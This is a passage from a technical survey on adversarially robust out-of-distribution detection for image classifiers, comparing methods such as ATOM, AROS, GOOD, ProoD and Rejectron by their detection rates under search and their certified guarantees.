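ATOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, has such an extra class, but uses photographs instead of noise. They come from TinyImages, a collection of about 79 million small images from the web. Most look nothing like normal data, so the network soon learns to reject them and gains little from seeing more. ATOM therefore selects harder ones. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, it draws 400,000 outliers at random and sorts them by their current novelty score. It skips the 50,000 that look most normal, because CIFAR-10 came from TinyImages and these may really be normal, and trains on the next 100,000. The inner search alters half of the selected outliers and no normal images.

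The tests used six other sets of images as anomalies, including house numbers, textures and scenes. With thresholds that reject 5% of normal images, the detectors accepted these shares of the anomalies on average:

| Training | Unaltered anomalies | Anomalies altered by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random outliers, no search (outlier exposure) | 3.7% | 99.9% |
| Selected outliers, no search | 1.9% | 99.9% |
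| Random outliers with search | 2.7% | 44.3% |
| Selected outliers with search (ATOM) | 1.7% | 20.6% |

Training against a search clearly matters, because without it a detector that misses only 2–4% of ordinary anomalies misses nearly all altered ones. The evidence for selecting hard outliers is less clear. When Chen and colleagues replaced the hard outliers with the 100,000 that looked most novel, which should be the least useful, the detector accepted 21.9% of altered anomalies, almost the same share as ATOM. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the same change raised the share from 38.7% to 62.7%, as their account predicts. They ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

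The averages also don't show the large differences between anomalies. Two of the six test sets come from the same collection of scene photographs. One contains small patches cut from them, and the other contains whole photographs shrunk to the same size. ATOM accepted less than 0.5% of each set when the images were unaltered. Under search, it accepted 0.4% of the patches and 52.8% of the shrunken photographs.

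### When the search alters normal images too

ACET and ATOM were tested against searches that altered only anomalies. A test that also alters normal images is harder to pass. Suppose every normal image scores 3, every anomaly scores 7, and a search can shift any score by up to 3. If the search alters only the anomalies, it can lower their scores to 4, and the AUC stays at 1. If it also raises the normal images to 6, they all score higher than the anomalies, and the AUC falls to 0.

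Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested detectors in this harder way, with a search of 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. They tested ATOM, their own AROS, and two detectors that use large pretrained networks. The first is ATD (Azizmalayeri et al., 2022). The second, from *RODEO* (2025), generates new outliers to suit each set of normal data and then trains adversarially on them.

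These are the main results with CIFAR-10 as normal data:

| Detector | Tested by | Anomalies | Altered in the test | l∞ distance | Clean AUC | AUC under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | Hein and colleagues | Noise | Anomalies | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ACET, trained on TinyImages | Chen and colleagues | Six image sets | Anomalies | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.781 |
| ATOM | Chen and colleagues | Six image sets | Anomalies | 8/255 | 0.992 | 0.889 |
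| ATOM | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | Both | 8/255 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | Both | 8/255 | 0.820 | 0.371 |
| RODEO | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | Both | 8/255 | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| AROS | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | Both | 8/255 | 0.882 | 0.801 |

Most of ATOM's drop from 0.889 to 0.016 probably comes from altering the normal images, which ATOM never does in training. The choice of anomalies doesn't explain all of it, because both teams tested ATOM on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, and the AUC under search there was 0.684 with only the anomalies altered and 0.025 with the normal images altered too. The second search was also stronger, but Chen and colleagues' own stronger search had lowered the average by only 0.05.

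The relevant test depends on what the opponent wants. A spammer alters only spam, so the second test is too severe for a spam filter. That test suits an opponent who can tamper with other people's mail and wants the filter to block it. ATOM's near-zero AUC therefore does not show that a search can easily find anomalies that ATOM accepts.

ATD and RODEO had scored better in their original tests. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute this to the mix of anomalies in those tests, which included handwritten digits that are easy to tell from colour photographs. In their own tests, RODEO's performance under search also depended on the anomalies. Its AUC was 0.378 against CIFAR-100 but 0.851 against scene photographs, where it did slightly better than AROS.

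These retests need some caution, because at least one set of the ATD results is probably a copying error. Mirzaei and Mathis give the same four ATD figures for two sets of scene photographs whether the normal data are CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and two different detectors are unlikely to agree to the last digit on all four.

### Stable features

AROS needs no auxiliary images. It first trains a classifier adversarially on normal images and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It then samples artificial outliers from the low-density edges of these Gaussians and trains a further layer to separate them from the features of normal images.

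This layer treats the features z as the starting position of a system that follows a learned equation, dz/dt = h(z). An equilibrium is a point where h is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. It is stable if points that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also drift back to it. Training encourages normal and artificial features to sit at separate stable equilibria, so that small disturbances should fade. A classical theorem gives a condition on the derivatives of h that guarantees this, and the training loss penalizes violations of that condition.

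The theorem does not provide a guarantee for the detector. It applies only near an equilibrium, without specifying how near, and it does not limit how far a small change in pixels can move the features. The loss also encourages the condition only at training points.

The stability loss accounts for most of AROS's measured robustness. Replacing it with an ordinary loss reduced the AUC under search against CIFAR-100 from 0.801 to 0.176. A version that kept the stability loss but never trained against a search still reached 0.567, which is surprising for a network without adversarial training. The dynamical system may make the gradient less useful to the search without removing the detector's errors. Two standard collections of stronger attacks lowered the AUC only to 0.789 and 0.764, but neither was designed for AROS.

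A test with random noise suggests that AROS does more than hamper the gradient. Ford and colleagues observed that defences that only hamper the gradient tend not to improve performance in noise. When Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise to all the test images, without any search, the AUC of AROS fell only from 0.882 to 0.843, while ATOM's fell from 0.942 to 0.573. Mirzaei and Mathis designed AROS themselves, however, and an attack on its dynamical system by another team would be a more convincing test.

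### Rotations, colours and generated images

Adversarial training covers only small changes to the outliers it uses. Even if a designer used every image in TinyImages, with all changes of up to 8/255, the resulting images would fill at most about 10^−3686 of the space of CIFAR-sized images. Protection anywhere else depends on how well the network generalizes.

A searcher who does not have to keep changes small can search over ordinary image corruptions without using gradients. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each anomaly, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five strengths, and kept the one the detector scored as most normal. ATOM had not been trained on corruptions, yet it accepted only 25% of these images as normal when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, compared with 56% for outlier exposure. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, ATOM accepted 93%.

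Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched more freely in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. One search rotated, shifted, scaled and slanted an image, and another changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third used an image generator, trained on the anomalies, that turns 64 numbers into a new picture, and looked for the numbers whose picture the detector scored as most normal. All three used only the detector's scores. They made random changes but favoured those that lowered the score, and this randomness helps a search escape dead ends.

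With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUCs were:

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes up to 0.01 | Rotation, scale and slant | Colour | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

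No detector was best overall. ATOM withstood the pixel changes almost perfectly and resisted rotation better than outlier exposure, which uses no search in training. Against generated house numbers, ATOM did no better than outlier exposure, and ACET did worse. CSI, which had trained on transformed copies of normal images, was weak against pixel changes but strong against the other searches. When the anomalies were faces, however, its AUC against generated images fell to 0.484, below ATOM's 0.771.

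An AUC still averages over many searches. To measure the worst case, Yoon and colleagues took the most normal-looking picture from 1,000 runs of the generator search and compared it with 10,000 normal photographs. ATOM scored this picture as more novel than only about 1,520 of them, so any threshold that rejects it would also reject about 85% of normal photographs. For CSI the figure is about 31%. Even without a search, ATOM would have to reject 38% of normal photographs to reject every house number in the ordinary test set.

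Pictures that fooled one detector often fooled others of similar design, as with ACET and outlier exposure. CSI and outlier exposure work differently, and each caught the other's worst cases. Requiring an input to pass both might therefore help, but Yoon and colleagues did not search for inputs that fool both at once, as a searcher who knew about the pair would.

These independent tests support one claim of ACET and ATOM, that training against altered outliers protects against small pixel changes to other anomalies. Chen and colleagues confirmed it for ACET with different outliers. Yoon and colleagues confirmed it for both methods, but their pixel search was weak because it made changes of at most 0.01 and did not use gradients. The broader claim that ATOM's protection extends to unfamiliar searches holds for some transformations but fails for generated images.

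### Dependence on the auxiliary outliers

Changing the outliers used in training can matter more than changing the method. Chen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with random crops of ImageNet photographs instead of TinyImages. The share of altered anomalies that ACET accepted fell from 74.5% to 17.1%, lower than ATOM's 20.6% with TinyImages. ATOM's share fell to 7.5%, although it accepted slightly more unaltered anomalies. ATOM outperformed the other methods with both sets of outliers, but its level of protection depended on the set. The paper's conclusion that ATOM's success does not depend on a particular set of outliers is therefore true only of its lead over the other methods.

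*RODEO* reports that performance depends heavily on the distance between the outliers and normal data. It proposes that useful outliers are diverse, close to normal data, and still distinguishable from it. These requirements conflict, since the closest outliers are the most likely to be normal. ATOM's rule of skipping the most normal-looking images is one compromise, and the best number to skip differed between datasets.

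Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that large and diverse sets of outliers are not always available. A designer may lack them for translation from a less widely spoken language, or for recordings of faulty machines, where faults are rare. Their method for text can work with few or no outliers, but they do not test it against a search. AROS also works without real outliers, and adding them raised its AUC under search only from 0.801 to 0.816.

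In a theoretical model by Chen and colleagues, well-placed outliers can reduce the number of normal examples needed to train a detector that resists a search. Normal data follow a bell curve in d dimensions with standard deviation σ, and the detector accepts a ball around its estimate of the centre. To resist a search, that estimate must lie within γσ of the true centre, where γ describes the margin between normal data and anomalies. The average of n normal examples typically misses the centre by σ√(d/n), so about d/γ² examples are necessary. With outliers that surround the normal data, about d/γ⁴ are enough. At d = 10,000 and γ² = 10, the number falls from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

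The saving can require an enormous number of outliers. If the outliers surround the normal data unevenly, the number in the theorem grows exponentially with γ⁴. In this example that is at least e^100, or about 10^43, even if the constant in the exponent is only 1. If they are spread evenly, a number on the order of d/γ² is enough, because the designer can average them to find the centre. But to collect such outliers, the designer would already need to know roughly where the edge of the normal data lies.

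## Certificates for out-of-distribution detectors

An adversarially trained detector may accept altered outliers that a search fails to find, whereas a certificate proves that there are none. For a detector that rejects inputs with low confidence, as ACET does, the certificate for an outlier z is an upper bound on the confidence at every input within a distance ε of z. If this bound is below the detector's threshold, every search within that distance fails, however much computing power it uses.

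The maximum confidence near an outlier is usually infeasible to compute, but it lies between the highest value a search finds and the certificate. Scoring each outlier by the search value gives the AUC under search, and scoring it by the certificate gives the guaranteed AUC. Suppose four normal images have confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and an outlier has 0.3. A search near the outlier finds an input with confidence 0.6, and the certificate is 0.75. The clean AUC is 1, the AUC under search is 0.75 and the guaranteed AUC is 0.5, so the worst-case AUC is between 0.5 and 0.75. Without a certificate, the guaranteed AUC is 0, because the confidence near every outlier might reach 1.

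### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes certificates for the l∞ distance by tracking a box of inputs through the network. The box has a centre c and a vector r of radii, one for each coordinate. A linear layer computes Wx + b, so its outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the new interval.

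Suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so the centre is (0.6, 0.4) and both radii are 0.1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. Their centres are 1.0 and 0.1, and both radii are 0.2. The first neuron's value therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second's lies between −0.1 and 0.3, or between 0 and 0.3 after the ReLU. If the network's output is the first value minus the second, it lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

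The true range is narrower, from 0.7 to 1.1. The first neuron reaches 1.2 only at the input (0.7, 0.5), where the second neuron is 0.1, not 0. Interval bounds ignore such connections between neurons. A detector that accepts outputs above 1.15 would reject every input in the box, but these bounds could not prove that.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be weak for general networks but become tight when training takes them into account. Computing them takes about two passes through the network, so a designer can do it at every training step.

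### Training on the bounds

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applied this to outliers in a method called GOOD. A classifier computes one output for each of its K classes and turns them into probabilities. Let u_kl be the interval bound on how far output k can exceed output l near an outlier. The probability of class k is then at most

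1 / Σ_l e^(−u_kl).

With ten classes, if no output can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or about 0.23. The lowest possible confidence is 0.1.

GOOD minimizes the classification error on normal images plus a penalty for the largest u_kl at each outlier. The bounds are very large at first, so the penalty grows only with their logarithm, and ε increases gradually during training. The outliers were 50 million photographs from TinyImages. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 has a certificate of 22.7% at an l∞ distance of 0.01.

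Some TinyImages photographs show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, and forcing low confidence around them also lowers confidence on normal images. GOOD can therefore apply the bounds to only the easiest share of outliers in each batch and train on the rest unaltered. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, increasing the share from 60% to 80% and then 100% raised the guaranteed AUC from 0.349 to 0.423 and then 0.542, but lowered the clean AUC from 0.886 to 0.856 and then 0.700.

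GOOD, when trained on the bounds for 80% of outliers, had the same classification accuracy as an ordinary network, 90.1%. Certified classifiers, such as those in Tramèr's comparison, have to resist changes to normal images and lose far more accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' classifier reached only 71.2% at a distance of 2/255. But GOOD needs a fairly shallow network to keep the bounds tight, and deeper ordinary networks reach about 95%.

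### A separate discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this limit by certifying a second, smaller network. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a discriminator that estimates the probability p(i|x) that x is normal. If x is an outlier, its class is meaningless, so each of the K classes gets an equal share:

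p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K.

The classifier's own probability p(y|x, i) is at most 1. If interval bounds show that p(i|x) is at most 0.2 everywhere near an outlier and there are 10 classes, the final confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. This holds even if a search finds a nearby input on which the classifier is completely certain.

The discriminator has a single output g(x), with p(i|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), so training needs one bound per outlier instead of one for each pair of classes. Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator to have high values on normal images and low upper bounds around outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier on the combined formula. The classifier already has low confidence on unaltered outliers, as in outlier exposure, and the discriminator limits how much altering them can raise that confidence. ProoD's accuracy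 on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network of the same design.

The discriminator often gives normal images a low p(i|x) too, so ProoD adds a constant Δ to g, which multiplies the odds that an input is normal by e^Δ. At Δ = 3, which ProoD uses for CIFAR-10, a certified probability of 0.2 becomes 0.83, and the certificate rises from 0.28 to 0.85. With house numbers as anomalies, the combined system had a higher clean AUC than the discriminator alone (0.983 versus 0.726) but a lower guaranteed AUC (0.533 versus 0.656). The "almost for free" in the title therefore refers to accuracy and clean detection, which ProoD keeps by accepting a weaker guarantee.

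### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds become useless for large networks that were not trained on them. Randomized smoothing works with any network, because it certifies the average output over noisy copies of an input. Let p be the average probability of a class when the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Two nearby inputs have noisy copies that largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ much. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), moving the input by an l2 distance of r raises the average to at most

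Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If p is 0.2 and r is half of σ, the new average is at most 0.37.

The bound is strong only for small l2 distances. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it an l2 distance of 0.55. With σ = 0.12, that is 4.6 standard deviations, and the bound for p = 0.2 rises to 0.9999. Smoothing at this noise level therefore guarantees almost nothing at an l∞ distance of 0.01, the distance that GOOD and ProoD use.

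Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, derive a different bound for outliers. They use the fact that a smoothed probability changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance. If p is above ½, the confidence within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) is at most

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

At p = 0.6 this gives 0.80, while the general formula gives 0.69 for the same distance. Above about p = 0.66 the bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. Franco and colleagues have no bound for outliers with p at or below ½, which the general formula does cover. They give these outliers a score of 0, the best possible result for the detector, so their l2 "guaranteed" AUCs, such as 0.89 for their own system on CIFAR-10, are not lower limits on the worst-case AUC.

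Nobody can compute the average over all noisy copies exactly, so Franco and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 copies of each input, with a failure probability of 0.001. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

DISTRO puts a diffusion denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. It keeps ProoD's discriminator, which supplies the whole l∞ certificate. The denoiser also helps with altered normal images, which ProoD is not designed to protect. When a search altered CIFAR-10 images within a limit of 8/255, DISTRO still labelled 27% of them correctly, while ProoD labelled none correctly.

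### How much the detectors guarantee

The searches and certificates in this table cover only l∞ changes to anomalies. "GOOD-80" applies the bounds to 80% of training outliers, and "GOOD-100" to all of them.

| Detector | Tested by | Normal data | Anomalies | Distance | Clean AUC | AUC under search | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | Bitterwolf and colleagues | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
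| GOOD-100 | Bitterwolf and colleagues | MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| GOOD-100 | Bitterwolf and colleagues | MNIST digits | Letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD-80 | Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| ProoD | Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.01 | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
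| ProoD | Meinke and colleagues | ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GOOD-80 | Franco and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 0.931 | 0.781 | 0.575 |
| ProoD | Franco and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| DISTRO | Franco and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |

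The strongest guarantee in the table is for house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies. With the two swapped, GOOD-100's guaranteed AUC was 0.569 and ProoD's was 0.533, even though the distance was smaller, at 0.01 (less than three of the 255 steps in a colour value) instead of 0.03. ProoD's guaranteed AUC of 0.197 rules out total failure but is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

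In the tests by Meinke and colleagues, ProoD's AUC under search was never more than 0.014 above its guaranteed AUC, so neither a better search nor a tighter bound could change the results much. The gap for DISTRO is 0.24, and some of it may come from a weak search. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.

Results for adversarially trained detectors without certificates vary far more. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, house numbers as anomalies and a distance of 0.01, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AUC under search of 0.880 for ACET. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with a different network and different outliers, and measured 0.046. They measured 0.241 for ATOM and report that the networks its designers released did even worse. This variation weakens the case that adversarial training protects reliably against small pixel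 changes.

Both the training and the search may explain the variation. Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and ATOM sometimes came out of training with almost no robustness. The output of these networks is also often constant around an outlier, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there cannot move. Meinke and colleagues started one of their searches from seven points around each image, including a version with less contrast, but a certificate doesn't depend on such choices.

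A respectable guaranteed AUC may still give no protection at a usable threshold. Suppose certificates cap every outlier's confidence at 0.5, and 60% of normal images have a confidence above 0.5. The guaranteed AUC is 0.6, but to be certain of rejecting the outliers, the detector must also reject the other 40% of normal images. When Franco and colleagues set thresholds that accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the certificates of ProoD and DISTRO did not guarantee that any outliers would be rejected. GOOD-80's certificates guaranteed the rejection of about 28% of outliers, averaged over sets that included pure noise.

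### Certificates for other scores and distances

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for certifying classifiers against l2 changes. A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses the output of such a network as a novelty score. If a search can move both normal inputs and anomalies by up to ε, an anomaly that scores more than 2ε above a normal input stays above it, so the designer can calculate a guaranteed AUC from the scores of the unmodified inputs, without running a search.

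Smoothing can also certify scores that have no upper limit, if the designer takes the median over noisy copies instead of the average. When an input moves by half of σ, its new median score lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of its old noisy scores. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, build a detector from the median and spread of noisy scores, but test it only with searches. Its best AUC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.59 when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. A certificate for the median would be empty at that distance, because such changes can move an image by 17 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1.

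Smoothing with more noise allows larger certified distances but can hide the anomaly. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of using smoothing to detect faulty products. It reports a certified AUC of 0.982 at an l2 distance of 0.2 for one product category.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) certifies detectors for sequences of measurements, where the l2 distance exaggerates small delays. Suppose 100 readings alternate between 0 and 0.1. Shifting them by one step changes every reading and gives an l2 distance of about 1. Dynamic time warping, which aligns the two series by stretching them before comparing them, gives a distance of about 0.14.

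Liu and colleagues certify this distance by finding an l2 radius r through smoothing and subtracting the effect of realignment. Let R be the largest l2 change that moving readings within the permitted time window could produce. By the triangle inequality, the detector's decision holds for every series within a warping distance of r − R. If the readings vary so much within the window that R exceeds r, the certified distance is zero. In the example, R is 1 if readings may move by one step, so an r of 1.2 certifies a distance of 0.2. The paper's formula gives 0.57, which is too high because it doesn't account for changes spread over many readings. A series at a warping distance of about 0.26 can lie outside the l2 radius.

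### Confidence far from the data

A certificate for a ball around an outlier does not limit confidence far from all data, where, as Hein and colleagues proved, ordinary ReLU networks approach 100% confidence in almost every direction. Other kinds of classifier do not have this problem. A radial basis function network adds up terms of the form e^(−γ·distance²), one for each training example, so all its outputs vanish far away. Hein and colleagues prove that its confidence is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

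(1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

where α measures how much the weights differ between classes. For γ = 1, α = 100, ten classes and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough.

Meinke and Hein gave a ReLU classifier a similar guarantee in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019). Their method, CCU, adds two density models, one for normal data and one for outliers, each a mixture of bell curves. Far from the data, the classifier's confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In a simplified example, suppose normal data has a bell curve of width 1 and outliers have one of width 2, both centred on zero. At a distance of 6, the normal density is less than three millionths of the outlier density, so the combined classifier treats the input as an outlier.

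CCU also limits confidence in regions around uniform noise, but its density models are too crude to separate similar photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU's guaranteed AUC under l∞ changes was 0 on every dataset they tried. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, a search for such changes lowered its AUC from 0.971 to 0.148.

ProoD's guarantee far from the data comes from requiring every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The layer's inputs come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and its output g can only fall as they grow. Suppose g = 2 − 0.5h₁ − h₂. If moving away from the data raises h₁ to 20 and leaves h₂ at 0, g is −8 and the probability of being normal is 0.0003. Meinke and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches 1/K along any direction in which at least one of these inputs keeps growing, and they found such growth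 in every case they checked. Their theorem gives no distance at which the confidence is guaranteed to be close to 1/K.

This guarantee matters less for images than the certificates around outliers do, because colour values have fixed limits. Franco and colleagues point out that low confidence at extreme inputs does not imply better detection within the usual range. The guarantee is more useful for measurements that have no natural maximum, provided the designer does not clip them first.

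### Outliers without a certificate

A certificate covers a small region around an outlier that the tester already has. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes some colour values by far more than 0.01, so even the shifted copy can lie outside the region. The designer can calculate a bound for a new input's neighbourhood, but cannot tell from that bound whether the input is an altered outlier.

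How well GOOD's guarantees extend to new kinds of outlier is known only from experiments. When it was trained on photographs, with MNIST digits as the normal data, its guaranteed AUC was 0.994 against other photographs converted to grey. Against letters, which it had never trained on, the guaranteed AUC was 0.033, although it detected unaltered letters very well.

The guaranteed AUC also averages over the outliers in the test set, whereas a searcher can choose the starting point. Meinke and colleagues considered taking the worst case over all outliers as well, but set it aside as uninteresting because a single outlier with high confidence would bring the AUC close to zero. A directed search looks for such an outlier, so their certificates cover the worst case only for a searcher who has to start from a given outlier.

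Certificates that don't cover detection power can hold while a detector misses almost all anomalies. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* certifies limits on a detector's false-positive rate and on the share of anomalies among the inputs it adopts as new normal examples. In a stress test, an attacker moved each anomaly towards the nearest normal example in feature space. Both certificates held throughout, but the detector's power fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when the anomalies had moved halfway, and to 0.4% when they had moved three-quarters of the way.

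## Guarantees by abstaining on arbitrary inputs

A classifier that may abstain can have guarantees that hold for any input, not just for small changes to known outliers. Its designer must assume something about the correct labels instead of about the inputs. The learner abstains when the rules that fit its training data disagree about an input's label, whether or not the input is novel.

Suppose the designer knows that the correct rule is a threshold on a line, so that every number below some unknown value is labelled negative and every other number positive. In the training data, the largest number labelled negative is 3 and the smallest labelled positive is 5. Every threshold that fits these examples labels 2 as negative and 1,000,000 as positive, but some label 4 as negative and others as positive. A learner that abstains between 3 and 5 and uses the shared label everywhere else never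 makes a mistake, even if an opponent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner chooses the input.

This learner is not a novelty detector, since it labels 1,000,000 even if it has never seen a number above 10. (The zero-risk procedure of Garov and Chaudhuri applies the same idea to unlabelled data.)

A slightly different class of rules makes the method useless. Suppose a number is labeled positive if it lies inside some unknown interval, and all the training examples are negative. Any number the learner hasn't seen could lie inside a tiny positive interval, so the learner has to abstain on everything except the training examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes training sets with only negative examples as an anomaly detection setting, because a designer who wants to catch illegal images may have only legal ones to learn from.

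### When abstention stays rare

The zero-mistake guarantee holds for every input, but how often the learner abstains depends on the class of rules and on where the inputs come from. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) shows how to learn any Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as AND and OR, with help from a teacher who breaks it into gates and teaches one per lesson. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, this early work required no mistakes and few abstentions. The teacher's help keeps the number of candidate rules small. If a gate takes two of 100 available signals, there are 4,950 pairs and 16 possible gates for each pair, so a computer can check all 79,200 candidates against the examples. Without such help, the requirement can be too strict. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning even rectangles from evenly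 spread data takes exponentially many examples.

In "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, an opponent may choose the whole sequence of inputs. The learner gets the correct answer each time it abstains, but it may abstain only a limited number of times. This works if each of those answers rules out many candidate rules. For example, suppose the correct label is whether an unknown subset of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones. The labels of 1100… and 0110… then determine the label of 1010…, their bitwise sum modulo 2. The learner has to abstain only on inputs that are not sums of earlier ones, which can happen at most 20 times.

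Thresholds can require far more abstentions in this setting. If the threshold is one of a million positions, an opponent can present the positions in order, and the learner may have to abstain nearly a million times because each answer removes only one candidate. If mistakes are acceptable, the learner can guess the label that most of the remaining thresholds give. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes and never abstains.

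El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. If the labels contain no noise and the learner's class of rules includes the correct one, the learner can be right about every input it answers. *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the noise-free assumption. The learner then matches the best rule in the class wherever it answers, and the region where it abstains shrinks with more data if the noise satisfies a certain condition.

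The speed depends on the disagreement coefficient, which is the share of inputs on which nearly correct rules disagree, divided by the maximum error rate allowed for each rule. Thresholds that are each wrong on at most 1% of inputs disagree on at most 2%, so the coefficient is 2. But if the correct rule labels everything negative, an interval that is wrong on 1% of inputs can lie anywhere. Together, such intervals disagree on every input, even if each is wrong on only 0.01%, so the coefficient has no upper limit.

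### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues allow a small share of mistakes and let the learner see a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Suppose again that the correct rule is an interval and that all 1,000 training examples are negative. The interval contains none of them, so it lies in a single gap between neighbouring examples. The learner abstains on every gap that holds 20 or more test inputs and labels everything else negative, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. If an opponent finds one number that the learner would mislabel and sends 500 copies, they all fall in the same gap and the learner abstains on them. If a learner instead fixes its accepted region in advance, an opponent who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely.

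Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension. It takes n labelled training examples from P, n unlabelled test inputs and an error tolerance ε:

1. Choose the classifier h that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the class contains the correct rule, h makes none.
2. Find the rule c in the class with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that Rejectron still accepts and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree.
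3. If the score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Disagreeing with h on a single training example lowers c's score by more than all the test inputs together can raise it, so the best c always agrees with h on the whole training set. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When Rejectron stops, at most a fraction ε of the test inputs have been accepted with a wrong label. Otherwise, the correct rule would have scored above ε in step 2.

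The false-positive rate stays low because Rejectron never rejects a training example. Its accepted region depends only on h and fewer than 1/ε other rules. When these rules come from a class of VC dimension d, there are too few such regions for one to contain all n training examples by chance while excluding many new inputs from P.

The guarantee holds against an opponent who sees the training data, the correct rule, h and the program. After n honest test inputs have come in from P, the opponent may replace any number of them with anything. With probability 1 − δ, the share of mistakes in the resulting batch and the share of the original honest inputs that fall in the rejected region are both at most

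√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

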